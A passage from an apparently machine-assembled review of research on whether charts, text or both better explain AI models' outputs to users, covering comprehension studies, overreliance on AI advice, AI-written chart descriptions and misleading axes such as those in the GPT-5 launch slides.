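Researchers could measure mistakes in content by asking models for charts with known correct values, then checking the labels, the formula and the plotted values at several slider settings. The settings would need to include extremes, because the faulty interest chart is exactly right after one year. A user can do a smaller check by working out 30 years at 10% in a separate calculator and comparing the result with the chart.

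## Charts and text compared directly

Several experiments with AI systems and apps have shown people both charts and text to test which they understand better. Their results conflict, partly because few of the comparisons were fair.

### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, the chart and the text have to contain the same information. Suppose one group sees a bar chart of twelve hotels' scores and another reads a sentence naming the best hotel. If the chart group is better at picking the fourth-best hotel, that is only because the sentence left it out. The information should also be equally easy to reach, since a format that shows a number on the screen has an advantage over one that puts it behind a button.

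Researchers often can't give a chart and a text exactly the same information. A line graph of 24 hourly temperatures lets readers compare any of 276 pairs, and no readable paragraph could describe them all. Researchers therefore tend to give both the same main message and accept that the graph contains more.

The experiment also has to test objective comprehension, with questions that don't favour either format. An answer option that repeats the text's wording helps people who read the text, and "Which bar is longest?" helps people who saw the chart.

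Finally, there have to be enough people. If each person answers one question, and the shares who answer correctly are $p_1$ with text and $p_2$ with a chart, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs about 350 people per group. With 20 per group, the chart would have to raise the share from 60% to about 94% to give the same chance of detection. Asking each person several questions, or having everyone use both formats, lowers both requirements.

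### How a weather app and a sleep app work

*What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?* (Hein, Ullrich and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close to this standard. Its 293 participants, mostly students, imagined using two apps. In one scenario, they checked a weather app to decide whether a friend's lemon tree, which couldn't tolerate 0°C or colder, could stay on the balcony overnight. In the other, a sleep-tracking ring recommended getting up half an hour earlier.

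Some people saw only the forecast or recommendation, while others also got a short written or graphic explanation. For the weather app, the text gave the forecast's possible error in degrees, and the graphic showed it as a band around the forecast line. For the sleep app, the text listed the data behind the recommendation, and the graphic showed a small graph for each kind of data, with smileys.

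People then chose which of four descriptions best matched how each app worked. Based on the overall average and the gaps between groups reported in the paper, about 82% of answers were right with text, 69% with graphics and 58% with no explanation. Text clearly beat both alternatives. The advantage of graphics over no explanation wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.07$).

People given text also felt they understood the apps better than people given graphics did, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, and were more satisfied with the explanation, by 0.84 points. But how well people felt they understood the apps was barely related to how well they actually did, with a correlation of 0.13.

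The test probably favoured text, though. The answer options were sentences about how the app worked, and the text group had just read such a sentence, while the graphics group had to put a picture into words. The researchers also didn't report what people would have done with the lemon tree. The graphic might have done better on that question. If the forecast was 3°C and could be wrong by 4 degrees, people with the graph could see the band cross zero, while people with the text would have to subtract.

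Hein and colleagues suspect that their graphics were too complex to understand quickly. The gaps in felt understanding and satisfaction were larger for the weather app, whose band is harder to interpret than a smiley, but the gap on the objective test didn't differ significantly between the apps.

### Matched information, but only ratings

Two other studies matched the information more closely but didn't test which format people understood better.

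In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained a calculator's estimates of gastro-oesophageal cancer risk. To measure a symptom's effect, the software recalculated the risk as if the patient didn't have it. For an invented patient with a 31.9% risk, the text version read "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". The chart version showed the same effects as red and green bars.

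| Felt understanding (0–10) | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 94 members of the public | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| 69 medical students | 6.81 | 6.73 |

The public found the text clearer, but the students rated the two formats about equally. Only half of each sample saw each of these formats, so the estimates are rough. For the public, text's advantage could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.9 points. Trust didn't differ significantly between the formats in either sample.

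The study did include an objective question, which asked what the percentages meant and offered four answers. But the researchers combined the two formats when they analysed the responses, so the results don't show which format people understood better. Across both formats, the paper's odds convert to about a 24% chance of a correct answer for a typical member of the public, which is no better than guessing, and 39% for a typical student.

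The six effects shown for the invented patient add up to 108 percentage points, more than three times the patient's total risk, because each one assumes that all the other features stay the same. A reader could easily add them up and reach the wrong conclusion with either format, however clear it felt.

Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual or Textual* that people preferred visual explanations to written ones. Their system recommends videos and articles about concepts that a student has marked as not understood. The visual version used coloured bands, bar charts and a word cloud to show how closely each recommendation matched those concepts, and the written version put the same similarity scores into sentences. All 54 participants used both versions.

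| Average rating | Text | Visual | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | no |
| Transparency (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.94 | no |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.64 | yes |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.21 | yes |

When asked directly, 46 of the 54 participants preferred the visual version, often because it was quicker to understand. But the visual version showed each recommendation's similarity scores straight away, whereas the written version hid them behind a "Show Similarity" button. Some participants liked the visuals because they didn't have to click, so a written version without the button might have done better.

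The paper also concludes that visuals led to more "appropriate trust", meaning that people relied on good recommendations and recognised bad ones. The experiment can't support this, because it measured trust with a questionnaire and didn't test whether people could spot a bad recommendation. For the same reason, the 46 votes are weak evidence about comprehension. Ul Ain and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which users preferred visual explanations but non-experts performed better with text.

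### Scores, rules and what-ifs

The best format may depend on the kind of explanation. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, tested this by presenting three kinds of explanation both as bars and as bulleted text. One of the two models in the experiment predicted a person's risk of obesity:

| Kind of explanation | What it tells the reader | What the bars showed |
|---|---|---|
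| Feature attribution | How much each feature pushed the prediction up or down | The size and direction of each push |
| Rule | Which conditions lead to the prediction | How much confidence each condition added |
| Counterfactual | Which changes would have altered the prediction | How far each change shifted the prediction |

In one rule, for example, the model predicted "obese" with 90% confidence for someone aged 23 to 26 who had a family history of obesity and did no physical activity. Family history alone gave 50% confidence, and adding age raised it to 71%.

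The other model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. For each model, six groups of 20 people saw one kind of explanation in one format, and a seventh group saw none, which makes 280 people in total. Each person made predictions for four cases, saw the AI's prediction and picked from a list the features that had mattered to it. Delaunay scored the picks in two ways:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct picks}}{\text{features in the explanation}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct picks}}{\text{all picks}}$$

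Someone who picks three features, two of them correct, when the explanation contains four has a recall of 50% and a precision of 67%.

In the obesity task, people had better recall with text when the explanation was a feature attribution or a rule, and with bars when it was a counterfactual. Delaunay had expected people to prefer bars for attributions and text for rules and counterfactuals, so only the expectation for rules matched the recall results.

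The finding needs to be replicated. It didn't appear in the reoffending task, or in precision or felt understanding in either task. Delaunay checked for this kind of pattern eight times, on four measures of understanding in each of the two tasks. If format made no difference and the checks were independent, there would be about an 8% chance of at least one result this strong ($p < 0.01$).

The kind of explanation had a clearer effect than the format. In the obesity task, median precision was about 0.9 with rules and 0.3 with counterfactuals, no better than with no explanation. A designer who wants people to know which features a model used might therefore gain more from using rules than from choosing between a chart and text.

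### Labelled food or written reasons

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) studied six interface designs for a higher-stakes decision. The designs included written and visual explanations, but the comparison between text and pictures was far from equal. The 108 participants looked at 20 pairs of meals and chose the better meal in each pair for someone with type 2 diabetes. They chose first by themselves, then after seeing the AI's choice, and finally with one of the six designs.

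The written version gave a reason, such as one meal having fewer carbohydrates. The visual version showed labelled boxes around the foods. The researchers had told the model to leave individual ingredients out of the text and, for the pictures, to list the foods without explanation. The two groups therefore got almost entirely different information, which could account for any difference between them.

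The paper also contradicts itself about which version worked. One results passage reports that accuracy rose significantly with visual explanations ($p = 0.018$) and that text offered too little information. The abstract and discussion attribute the gain to text and say that visual explanations didn't significantly improve performance. The condition labels seem to be mixed up elsewhere too, since the prose gives the highest confidence rating, 6.0 out of 7, for text, while a table gives it for visuals. With only 18 people per design, even consistent results would have been weak evidence.

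The study does show how much people overrelied on the AI before they saw any explanation. In 203 cases, people chose the right meal by themselves and then saw the AI recommend the wrong one. They switched to the wrong meal in 94 of those cases (46%).

### Heatmaps and written explanations of chest X-rays

In medicine, an explanation that makes a wrong suggestion more convincing could harm a patient. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examined this risk with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists.

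Each participant read 80 X-rays. Each X-ray came with information about the patient and one finding, such as pneumonia, that an AI had suggested, and the participant judged whether the finding was present. Twenty X-rays had no explanation, 20 had a heatmap, 20 had a written explanation, and 20 had both. Participants thought they were using four different AI models, but all the suggestions came from the same one. The researchers chose the cases so that this model was right 70% of the time.

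The researchers made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a common method for finding the areas of an image that contributed most to a prediction. An image model turns the X-ray into many small grids of numbers, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM works out how strongly the score for "pneumonia" depends on each grid, then combines the grids:

$$\text{heat in a cell} = \max\left(0,\ w_1A_1 + w_2A_2 + \dots + w_nA_n\right)$$

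$A_1$ is the first grid's value in that cell, and $w_1$ is how much a small increase in that grid's values changes the score, on average. The software then stretches the result over the X-ray. This model's final grids were only seven by seven cells, so each cell covers about 2% of the image. A heatmap can direct a doctor to the lower left lung, but it can't show what the model detected there.

The written explanations could include the location, size and severity of a finding, and how certain it was. A language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote them. It wrote each explanation after receiving the predicted finding, so it could produce a professional-sounding case for a wrong answer. The experiment compares two common kinds of explanation, but the text and the heatmaps differed in content as well as format.

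Three radiologists judged whether the AI's suggestions were right and rated how factually correct each explanation was. These can come apart. A text might accurately describe a shadow on the lung but support the wrong diagnosis. The researchers split the explanations into a less correct half and a more correct half, which gives four situations:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
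|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | Reveals the mistake | Misleads |
| AI is right | Confuses | Convinces |

Across all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays, but this average combines opposite effects. When the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. This is probably because text made people more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

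The most worrying case is when the AI's suggestion is wrong but the written explanation is fairly accurate. People were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI in that case than when they had no explanation. The paper calls the overreliance caused by text "severe", which seems too strong for the study as a whole, since people agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and an average of 63.8% of the time with the other displays.

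Combining the formats worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, so that good explanations came with right suggestions and poor ones with wrong suggestions. The paper's figures imply these accuracies for such cases:

| Display | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Heatmap and text | 83.6% |
| Heatmap | 79.1% |
| No explanation | 77.3% |
| Text | 76.5% |

Kayser and colleagues suggest that people used the visual and written clues together to work out whether the AI was right. Adding a heatmap reduced the overreliance that text caused, but it didn't make misleading explanations safe. A doctor can't know in advance whether an explanation's quality matches that of the advice. When it didn't match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps and, on weaker evidence, by 3.9 points with the combination.

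Participants ranked text highest on average, just ahead of text and heatmaps combined, though text alone wasn't the safest display. They ranked heatmaps lowest, below no explanation. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Reading the text added little time. People took 36 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 40 with a heatmap and 43 with text or both.

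### Do charts suit quantities and text suit processes?

A common explanation for mixed results like these is that charts are better for comparing quantities, while text is better for rules, causes and processes.

| Study and task | Information shown | Measure | Better format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues: weather and sleep apps | How the app produced its output | Choosing the right description | Text |
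| Delaunay: obesity | Feature attributions or rules | Recall of features | Text |
| Delaunay: obesity | Counterfactuals | Recall of features | Bars |
| Delaunay: reoffending | All three kinds | Recall of features | No clear difference |
| Rago and colleagues: cancer risk, public | Effect of each feature on the risk | Felt understanding | Text |
| Rago and colleagues: cancer risk, students | Effect of each feature on the risk | Felt understanding | No clear difference |
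| Ul Ain and colleagues: study materials | Similarity scores | Trust and satisfaction | Visual |
| Chen and colleagues: meals | Reasons (text) or food labels (picture) | Correct choices | Contradictory report |
| Kayser and colleagues: X-rays, AI wrong | Written findings or heatmap | Correct judgements | Heatmap |
| Kayser and colleagues: X-rays, all cases | Written findings or heatmap | Correct judgements | No clear difference |

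There is some support for using text to explain how a system works or what its rules are. People understood the workings of an app better from sentences, and they remembered or found more of a rule's conditions in a list. There is much less support for using charts to show quantities. Text did better for feature attributions in the obesity task, and the public found it clearer for effects on cancer risk. People rated text, tables and bars about equally for showing the percentages of positive and negative hotel opinions.

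These results don't refute the claim about charts, because hardly any of the experiments tested it fairly. Delaunay's bars showed amounts, but readers were asked to pick out the names of features, which they could do without looking at the length of a bar. Rago and colleagues asked people to name the most important feature, but used the answers as an attention check and didn't compare them between formats. None of the studies in the table reports whether people judged the difference between two amounts better from a chart or from text.

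Cognitive fit theory may be a better guide because it considers the reader's task as well as the kind of information. A sentence about how an app works already answers a question about how it works, much as a list of chatbot replies suited questions about particular replies.

The theory still doesn't explain why bars helped with counterfactuals in the obesity task, where the list named the same features just as directly. It also doesn't explain the X-ray results, where the main difference was how readily people believed the AI. A written explanation can be easier to follow than a heatmap and can therefore do more harm when the AI is wrong.

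A direct test would present the same feature attributions and the same rules as both charts and text, and ask every participant to compare amounts and describe how the model decides. If charts suit quantities, people should compare amounts better with charts than with text, but describe the model's decisions less well. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in correct answers to a single question would take about 700 people for each chart-and-text pair, more than twice as many as took part in any of these studies.

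## Charts combined with text, mental effort and differences between readers

Designers can also use a chart and text together. Whether this works better than either alone depends on what the words add, when people read them and who the readers are.

### What a sentence can add to a chart

Suppose a bar chart shows that 80% of the comments about a hotel's rooms are positive, but only 40% of those about its staff. Text beside the chart can give the main point, such as "Guests like the rooms more than the staff." It can also explain that each bar shows the share of comments the software labelled positive, so readers don't mistake 80% for a rating of 8 out of 10. If the staff figure comes from just ten comments, the text can mention that too, since the bar doesn't show it.

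Readers will probably notice such sentences. People look at titles, labels and captions within the first three seconds, usually before the data, according to research cited in *An Analysis of Text Functions in Information Visualization* (2025). *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of work on text and charts, describes an experiment in which people understood data better when designers removed clutter and added notes on the important parts.

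But repeating a chart in words can make the information harder to understand. In an earlier experiment that Bancilhon and colleagues describe, adding a diagram to a written probability problem helped only when the researchers removed the numbers from the text. Readers given both the numbers and the diagram may struggle to match each number to part of the picture. A caption far from the chart also makes readers look back and forth, and putting labels directly on the bars avoids this.

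### How words steer the reader

Text can also affect what people look for in a chart. In *Multimodal Data Comprehension*, Wang, Sun and Szafir (2026) tested this with 12 New York Times charts and paragraphs from the same articles. Sixty people online and eight in person described the data after seeing either the chart or the text, then again after seeing the other.

People who saw the chart first noticed various patterns and guessed at causes. With a chart of groundwater and corn yields in Kansas, for example, half of the online participants linked the falling water level to the yields. The text then helped some people correct their guesses. People who read the text first mostly used the chart to confirm it. By the paper's count, participants mentioned secondary patterns 69 times when the chart came first and 22 times when the text came first.

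None of the text-first descriptions challenged the article's claims. That was reasonable, because journalists had written the text to go with the charts. But if a language model wrote a misleading caption, the same habit of not questioning the text could keep readers from noticing.

Text can influence a chart's readers only to a limited extent. *An Analysis of Text Functions in Information Visualization* describes a study in which notes favouring one outcome made the designer seem biased but hardly changed readers' own predictions. It also reports that captions have more influence when they point to something that already stands out in the chart.

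### Explanations written by a language model

Charts that explain AI models often need more explanation than newspaper charts. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel tested whether a language model could write that explanation. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol seven visual explanations from earlier research, with background on each prediction model, and had it write a text explanation of each visual. The seven included coloured words in a person's biography, a SHAP chart of a patient's risk of death and a heatmap of a circuit board.

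All 128 participants saw the seven scenarios both with and without the written explanations, and each time rated how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction. With the explanations, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust rose by 0.26 points, to about 4.0. The gain in understanding was smallest for the coloured words (0.19) and largest for the circuit board (0.53).

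The study did not test objective comprehension or whether the added trust was warranted. Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. The researchers say this could mean that people understood the charts better, or that logical-sounding text only made them feel they did.

The text also gave people reasons for trust that weren't in the charts. The researchers had told the language model to include any relevant accuracy improvements from the original studies, so its explanation of the circuit-board heatmap ended with the statement that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This could increase trust without helping anyone read the heatmap. Other parts of the explanation were more useful for reading it, such as the note that yellow marks a strong influence and the warning that the heatmap shows where the model found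 an anomaly but not why it occurred.

The circuit-board explanation is nearly 200 words long, but across the scenarios people spent only about 5% longer on pages with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time working out the chart, or many may have skimmed it. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, though the gains were similar in that group.

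*ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports a similar pattern, also based on people's ratings. Laypeople found a SHAP chart easier to understand with general text beside it, and easier still when the text was specific to the context.

### A probability problem in words and icons

Bancilhon and colleagues' 2023 study did test objective comprehension. In one problem, 30 of 100 students take a course in entrepreneurship. Of those 30, 20 plan to go into business, as do 10 of the other 70. People had to work out how many students plan to go into business (30) and how many of those take the course (20).

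The researchers presented problems like this as text, as an icon array or as both in two experiments, with 299 and 152 people. Some people also had to remember a pattern of four dots while they worked.

| Both answers exactly right | Text | Icon array | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 31% | 43% | 49% |
| First experiment, remembering dots | 34% | 57% | 39% |
| Second experiment | 22% | 47% | 42% |
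| Second experiment, remembering dots | 26% | 42% | 52% |

Text came last every time, but the differences in the first experiment weren't statistically significant. The size of people's errors showed a clearer difference. When people in that experiment had no dots to remember, their median error was a factor of about 1.7 with text, 1.25 with the icon array and 1.05 with both. In the second experiment, significantly more people without dots to remember got exact answers with the array than with text. Among those who had to remember dots, significantly more got exact answers with the combination than with text. Repeating the numbers in words and icons did no clear harm.

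The researchers also measured working memory by having people remember sequences of pictures while solving sums. In the first experiment, people with low working memory gave answers closer to the correct ones with the visualization alone than with text alone. People with high working memory did about equally well with all three formats.

This result comes from the 170 people who had no dots to remember, about 28 for each combination of format and memory group. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, which gives weaker evidence than directly testing whether format mattered more to one group than the other.

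The evidence about effort is more mixed. Having to remember the dots didn't significantly affect people's answers, and its effect didn't differ clearly between formats. The researchers suggest that the dot pattern was too easy to remember or that people wrote it down. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people with low working memory reported less time pressure, physical demand and frustration with the combination than with text alone. The formats didn't differ significantly on mental demand or effort, the two ratings closest to cognitive effort.

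The study therefore gives some reason to use icons for people who have trouble keeping several numbers in mind. It doesn't show that charts generally take less effort, and people with high working memory gained no clear benefit from them.

### Advice for people with chronic pain

In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2023), Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested an app that gave advice to 262 people with experience of chronic pain. If someone reported feeling scared during a flare-up, the app might recommend a mindfulness exercise. The written explanation was that negative emotions make people perceive more pain and that mindfulness can reduce those emotions. The visual explanation showed the themes in the person's answers and highlighted the ones that had led to the recommendation. A hybrid version showed both.

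Each person used either the text or the visual explanation first, and then the hybrid. The hybrid was the favourite of 84% of those who started with the visual explanation and 74% of those who started with text. People found the visual explanation quick to scan, but some saw it as a summary of their own answers instead of an explanation. The text had more detail but was less engaging. A few people found the two together overwhelming.

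Despite this strong preference, trust, transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction didn't change significantly. The paper reports a rise only in perceived usefulness, and even that is uncertain. When the researchers split people by how much they enjoy hard thinking, usefulness changed by an average of +1.6 points out of 100 in one group and −3.9 in the other, which suggests a slight fall overall. Participants also always saw the hybrid second, so the order may have affected their ratings. The researchers didn't measure understanding.

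The two parts of the hybrid contained different information, which may be why people liked having both. In the chest X-ray study, too, doctors seemed to use heatmaps and text as separate clues. Text beside a chart is probably more useful when it gives a reason than when it repeats the values of the bars.

### Do different readers need different displays?

Some people read every format better than others do, which is a reason to simplify displays or teach people to read them. Personalising displays makes sense only if different formats suit different people, and there is much less evidence for that.

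In Scalia and colleagues' trial, readers skilled with graphs and numbers did better with both icon arrays and bar graphs, but neither format clearly suited one group more than the other. Personal characteristics made little difference with SHAP charts. *Model Literacy* (2026) notes that researchers don't always define or test chart-reading skill in the same way, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies. These tests also tend not to measure whether someone understands the model behind the chart.

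Spatial ability is the capacity to process visual and spatial information, such as picturing how a folded sheet of paper will look when opened. People with more of it solved Bancilhon and colleagues' problems more accurately. In an earlier study they cite, people with high spatial ability did better with a picture alone than with text alone. A picture may therefore help people with strong spatial ability as well as people with weak working memory, so reserving pictures for less able readers would be too simple.

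The evidence on expertise is also mixed. In Truss and colleagues' study, the text increased perceived understanding most among people who seldom used tools for explaining AI. But 59% of participants said they used such tools at least weekly. That seems high for a general online sample, so some may have misunderstood the question.

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science students answered questions about displays of a language model's inner workings. The correlation between their scores and their experience with language models was 0.30, which was not significant. With 18 people, it would have had to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study is too small to show that expertise doesn't matter.

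Several researchers have studied need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy effortful thinking. In the chronic-pain study, people with a high need for cognition trusted the hybrid less than the single format, by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, while the others trusted it about 2 points more. Most people in both groups still preferred the hybrid.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano found no such split among 288 people judging loan applications. Need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy or to how difficult people found the decisions. The AI's confidence did make a difference, and people found decisions easier when it was high.

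Earlier studies that Cau and Spano review also conflict. In one, explanations of music recommendations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need less confident. A follow-up found no effect. In the first study, people had to open the explanations themselves, while the follow-up always showed them. Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition may matter mainly when people have to take an extra step to see an explanation, although one nutrition study found a difference without requiring such a step.

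Ratings can also depend on how easily people are satisfied. In the chronic-pain study, easily satisfied people rated the explanations 10 to 15 points higher than others did on trust, transparency, persuasiveness, satisfaction and usefulness. If one group in an experiment happened to include more of them, that group's display could look better than it was.

### Readers who can't see the chart

Many blind people and people with low vision use a screen reader, software that reads text aloud or sends it to a braille display. To convey a chart, a screen reader usually relies on a data table or alt text, a written description attached to the image. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026) cites an audit of research papers on accessibility and human–computer interaction, in which about half of the figures with alt text had uninformative descriptions.

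Research on explainable AI has mostly overlooked people with visual impairments. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies in which users evaluated explanations. Three discussed accessibility, mainly for colour-blind people, and only one included participants who reported a visual impairment. Labarta and colleagues later included such participants, but improving the colour palette doesn't help people who can't see the image.

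*GeoVisA11y* (2026) explains that the usual alternatives have drawbacks. A data table makes broad patterns hard to find, and fixed alt text gives readers someone else's interpretation without letting them explore the data.

One common scheme divides chart descriptions into four levels. For the SHAP bar chart of the invented house, they might be:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| How the chart works | "Each bar shows how much a feature raised or lowered the predicted price, in thousands of dollars." |
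| Values | "Rooms added 4.0, the crime rate subtracted 2.5 and the pupil–teacher ratio added 1.0." |
| Pattern | "The number of rooms had more influence than the other two features together." |
| Context | "Buyers pay less here because they are afraid of crime." |

The first three sentences describe the chart, but the fourth needs outside evidence. A sighted reader can see that the chart doesn't support it, while a blind reader may have no way to check.

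Eliza and Rahman (2026) studied this problem in *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* with 102 charts and three AI models. The models wrote 1,224 descriptions and labelled each claim as direct, derived or speculative. In the sections on real-world significance, they labelled 73.9% of the claims speculative.

The researchers also checked numbers in the claims labelled direct, and 77.5% matched the data. This isn't an accuracy rate, because a number could match even if the model attached it to the wrong bar. The test also allowed an error of at least 0.5, so on a chart of probabilities from 0 to 1, it would accept 0.14 when the true value was 0.62. It could also reject a correct calculation whose result wasn't in the data.

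Giving the models data tables, captions or similar material along with the image improved the match for two of the three. Adding the image to that material didn't consistently improve it. A designer who wants an AI-written description should therefore supply the data behind the chart, not just a screenshot. Eliza and Rahman didn't test whether the descriptions helped blind readers.

Errors in a chart description may matter more to people who depend on it. *MatplotAlt* (2025) presents a tool that writes alt text for charts. When its developers checked the output, a blind colleague judged mistakes more harshly because they misled him about the data. The paper suggests giving readers access to the original data or letting a sighted colleague check the description.

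Preliminary findings from Peixoto and colleagues suggest that people who can't use visual explanations understand simplified explanations better than detailed ones. An AI tool could give a short summary first, then let readers open the full table and ask questions such as "Which feature lowered the price most?"

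## When a clear chart gives the wrong impression

People can read a chart easily and still come away with a false belief. The bars may not match the numbers, readers may conclude more than the chart shows, or the explanation behind the chart may be wrong. A better chart design can fix only some of these problems.

### Where the axis starts

Suppose one model answers 92% of test questions correctly and another answers 94%. If a bar chart's axis starts at zero, the two bars look almost the same. If it starts at 90, the bars are 2 and 4 units tall, so the second is twice as tall as the first, even though the second model gave only 2.2% more correct answers.

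For two values $a$ and $b$ on an axis that starts at $s$, the second bar's height divided by the first's is

$$\frac{b - s}{a - s}$$

| Axis starts at | Bar heights | How much taller the second bar looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 and 94 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 42 and 44 | 4.8% |
| 80 | 12 and 14 | 17% |
| 90 | 2 and 4 | 100% |
| 91 | 1 and 3 | 200% |

An axis distorts the comparison most when it starts just below the values shown, so starting at 50 does little harm here and starting at 91 does a lot. Traffic-light cut-offs and positive-or-negative ratings can also exaggerate a small difference by putting two close values in different categories.

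Starting the accuracy axis at zero isn't always the best solution, though. The two models get 8% and 6% of the questions wrong, so the second makes a quarter fewer mistakes. If mistakes are what matter, two nearly identical accuracy bars hide an important difference. The designer could instead chart the error rates on an axis that starts at zero.

Replacing the bars with dots helps because a dot has no length to misjudge, but the range of the axis still matters. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) showed people how far two boulders slid, with a dot for each average. One version had an axis from 99 to 105 and lines showing the uncertainty about each average. Another had an axis from 70 to 130 and longer lines showing how much individual slides varied. People overestimated the better boulder's advantage more with the first version. Redrawing the first version on the wider axis reduced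 their errors, but less than showing the variation between slides did.

A bar can also mislead when its length is right. A bar that represents an average fills the space on one side of that average, and people tend to think that values inside the bar are more likely than values equally far from the average but outside it. *Biasing and Debiasing Health Decisions with Bar Graphs* (Okan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people saw an average of zero for a material's tensile strength. They often wanted to increase the strength if the bar rose from an axis below, and to decrease it if the bar hung from an axis above. In the paper's own experiments, people interpreted the data more accurately when dots replaced the bars. People who were better at reading graphs showed the largest bias.

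### The GPT-5 launch charts

In August 2025, OpenAI showed two faulty bar charts during its livestream launching GPT-5. One compared scores on a coding test:

| Model | Printed score | Bar on the slide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 52.8% | Taller than o3's |
| o3, an older model | 69.1% | Same height as GPT-4o's |
| GPT-4o, an older model | 30.8% | Same height as o3's |

Changing where the axis starts could not have produced these bars, because it never changes which bar is taller. A reader who looked only at the bar heights would have ranked GPT-5 without extended reasoning above o3, although it scored 16 points lower. Futurism's *Off the Charts* accused OpenAI of trying to make the lower score look better.

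The other chart showed how often models behaved deceptively. For coding tasks, it listed rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but GPT-5's bar was shorter. This time the number was wrong, since OpenAI's blog post put GPT-5's rate at 16.5%. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* reports that the graphs made the model seem better at avoiding deception than it was. If 16.5% is correct, however, the printed figure made GPT-5 look worse than it was, and the short bar was more accurate.

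Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on Reddit that the numbers on one slide were accurate but "we screwed up the bar charts", and that the numbers on another slide were wrong. According to Tech.co, he blamed tired staff who had been working late, not AI. OpenAI apologised and corrected the charts in its blog post.

Software that draws each bar from its number would have prevented the first error but not the second. Printing the numbers made both errors easier to catch because viewers could see that the numbers and bars disagreed, though they couldn't tell from the slide which was correct.

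### Reading more into a chart than it shows

An accurate chart can still leave readers with false beliefs, as when people used SHAP charts to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* measured how common such mistakes are by testing people separately on what an explanation stated and on related information it left out.

The 200 participants, all in the UK, saw explanations of models that predicted a person's risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, in random order and for four different diseases:

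- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a map showing how the prediction for one person would change if two of the measurements changed
- a sentence giving a change that would alter the person's prediction
- the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One was about information the explanation gave, and the other was about information it left out. One statement about the bar chart was that increasing someone's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The bars showed how much these measurements affected the prediction but not in which direction, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

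The paper gives the percentages in the first column below and the 39% in the second. The other three figures in the second column are estimates converted from its regression coefficients.

| Explanation | Stated information correct | Unstated information correct |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | 20% |
| Sentence about a change | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | 27% |

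Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. For three of the four explanations, people did worse than that on questions about unstated information, and most of them drew a conclusion that the explanation didn't support.

The two pictures were the easiest explanations to understand, but people misread them most. This doesn't show that pictures cause misreading, because the four explanations contained different information and each had its own test statements. Some people may also have answered the BMI question from what they knew about diabetes rather than from the chart. Many seemed reluctant to choose "cannot infer". It was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but people chose it for an average of 1.9.

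People were only slightly less confident about unstated information than stated information, even though they did much worse on it. Their confidence averaged 67 out of 100 for unstated information and 72 for stated information. For stated information, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. For unstated information about the bar chart and the model itself, people who answered incorrectly were more confident. The difference wasn't significant for the other two explanations.

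People who did well on the information an explanation stated did about as badly as everyone else on the information it left unstated. A designer who tests only whether people can read the bars could therefore approve a chart that most of them misinterpret.

The researchers used simple models whose workings are fully visible, so they knew the explanations were accurate and the mistakes came from how people interpreted them. The paper suggests stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations to fill the gaps. Xuan and colleagues later tried this with some success in their chatbot for SHAP charts.

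### Do charts persuade because they look scientific?

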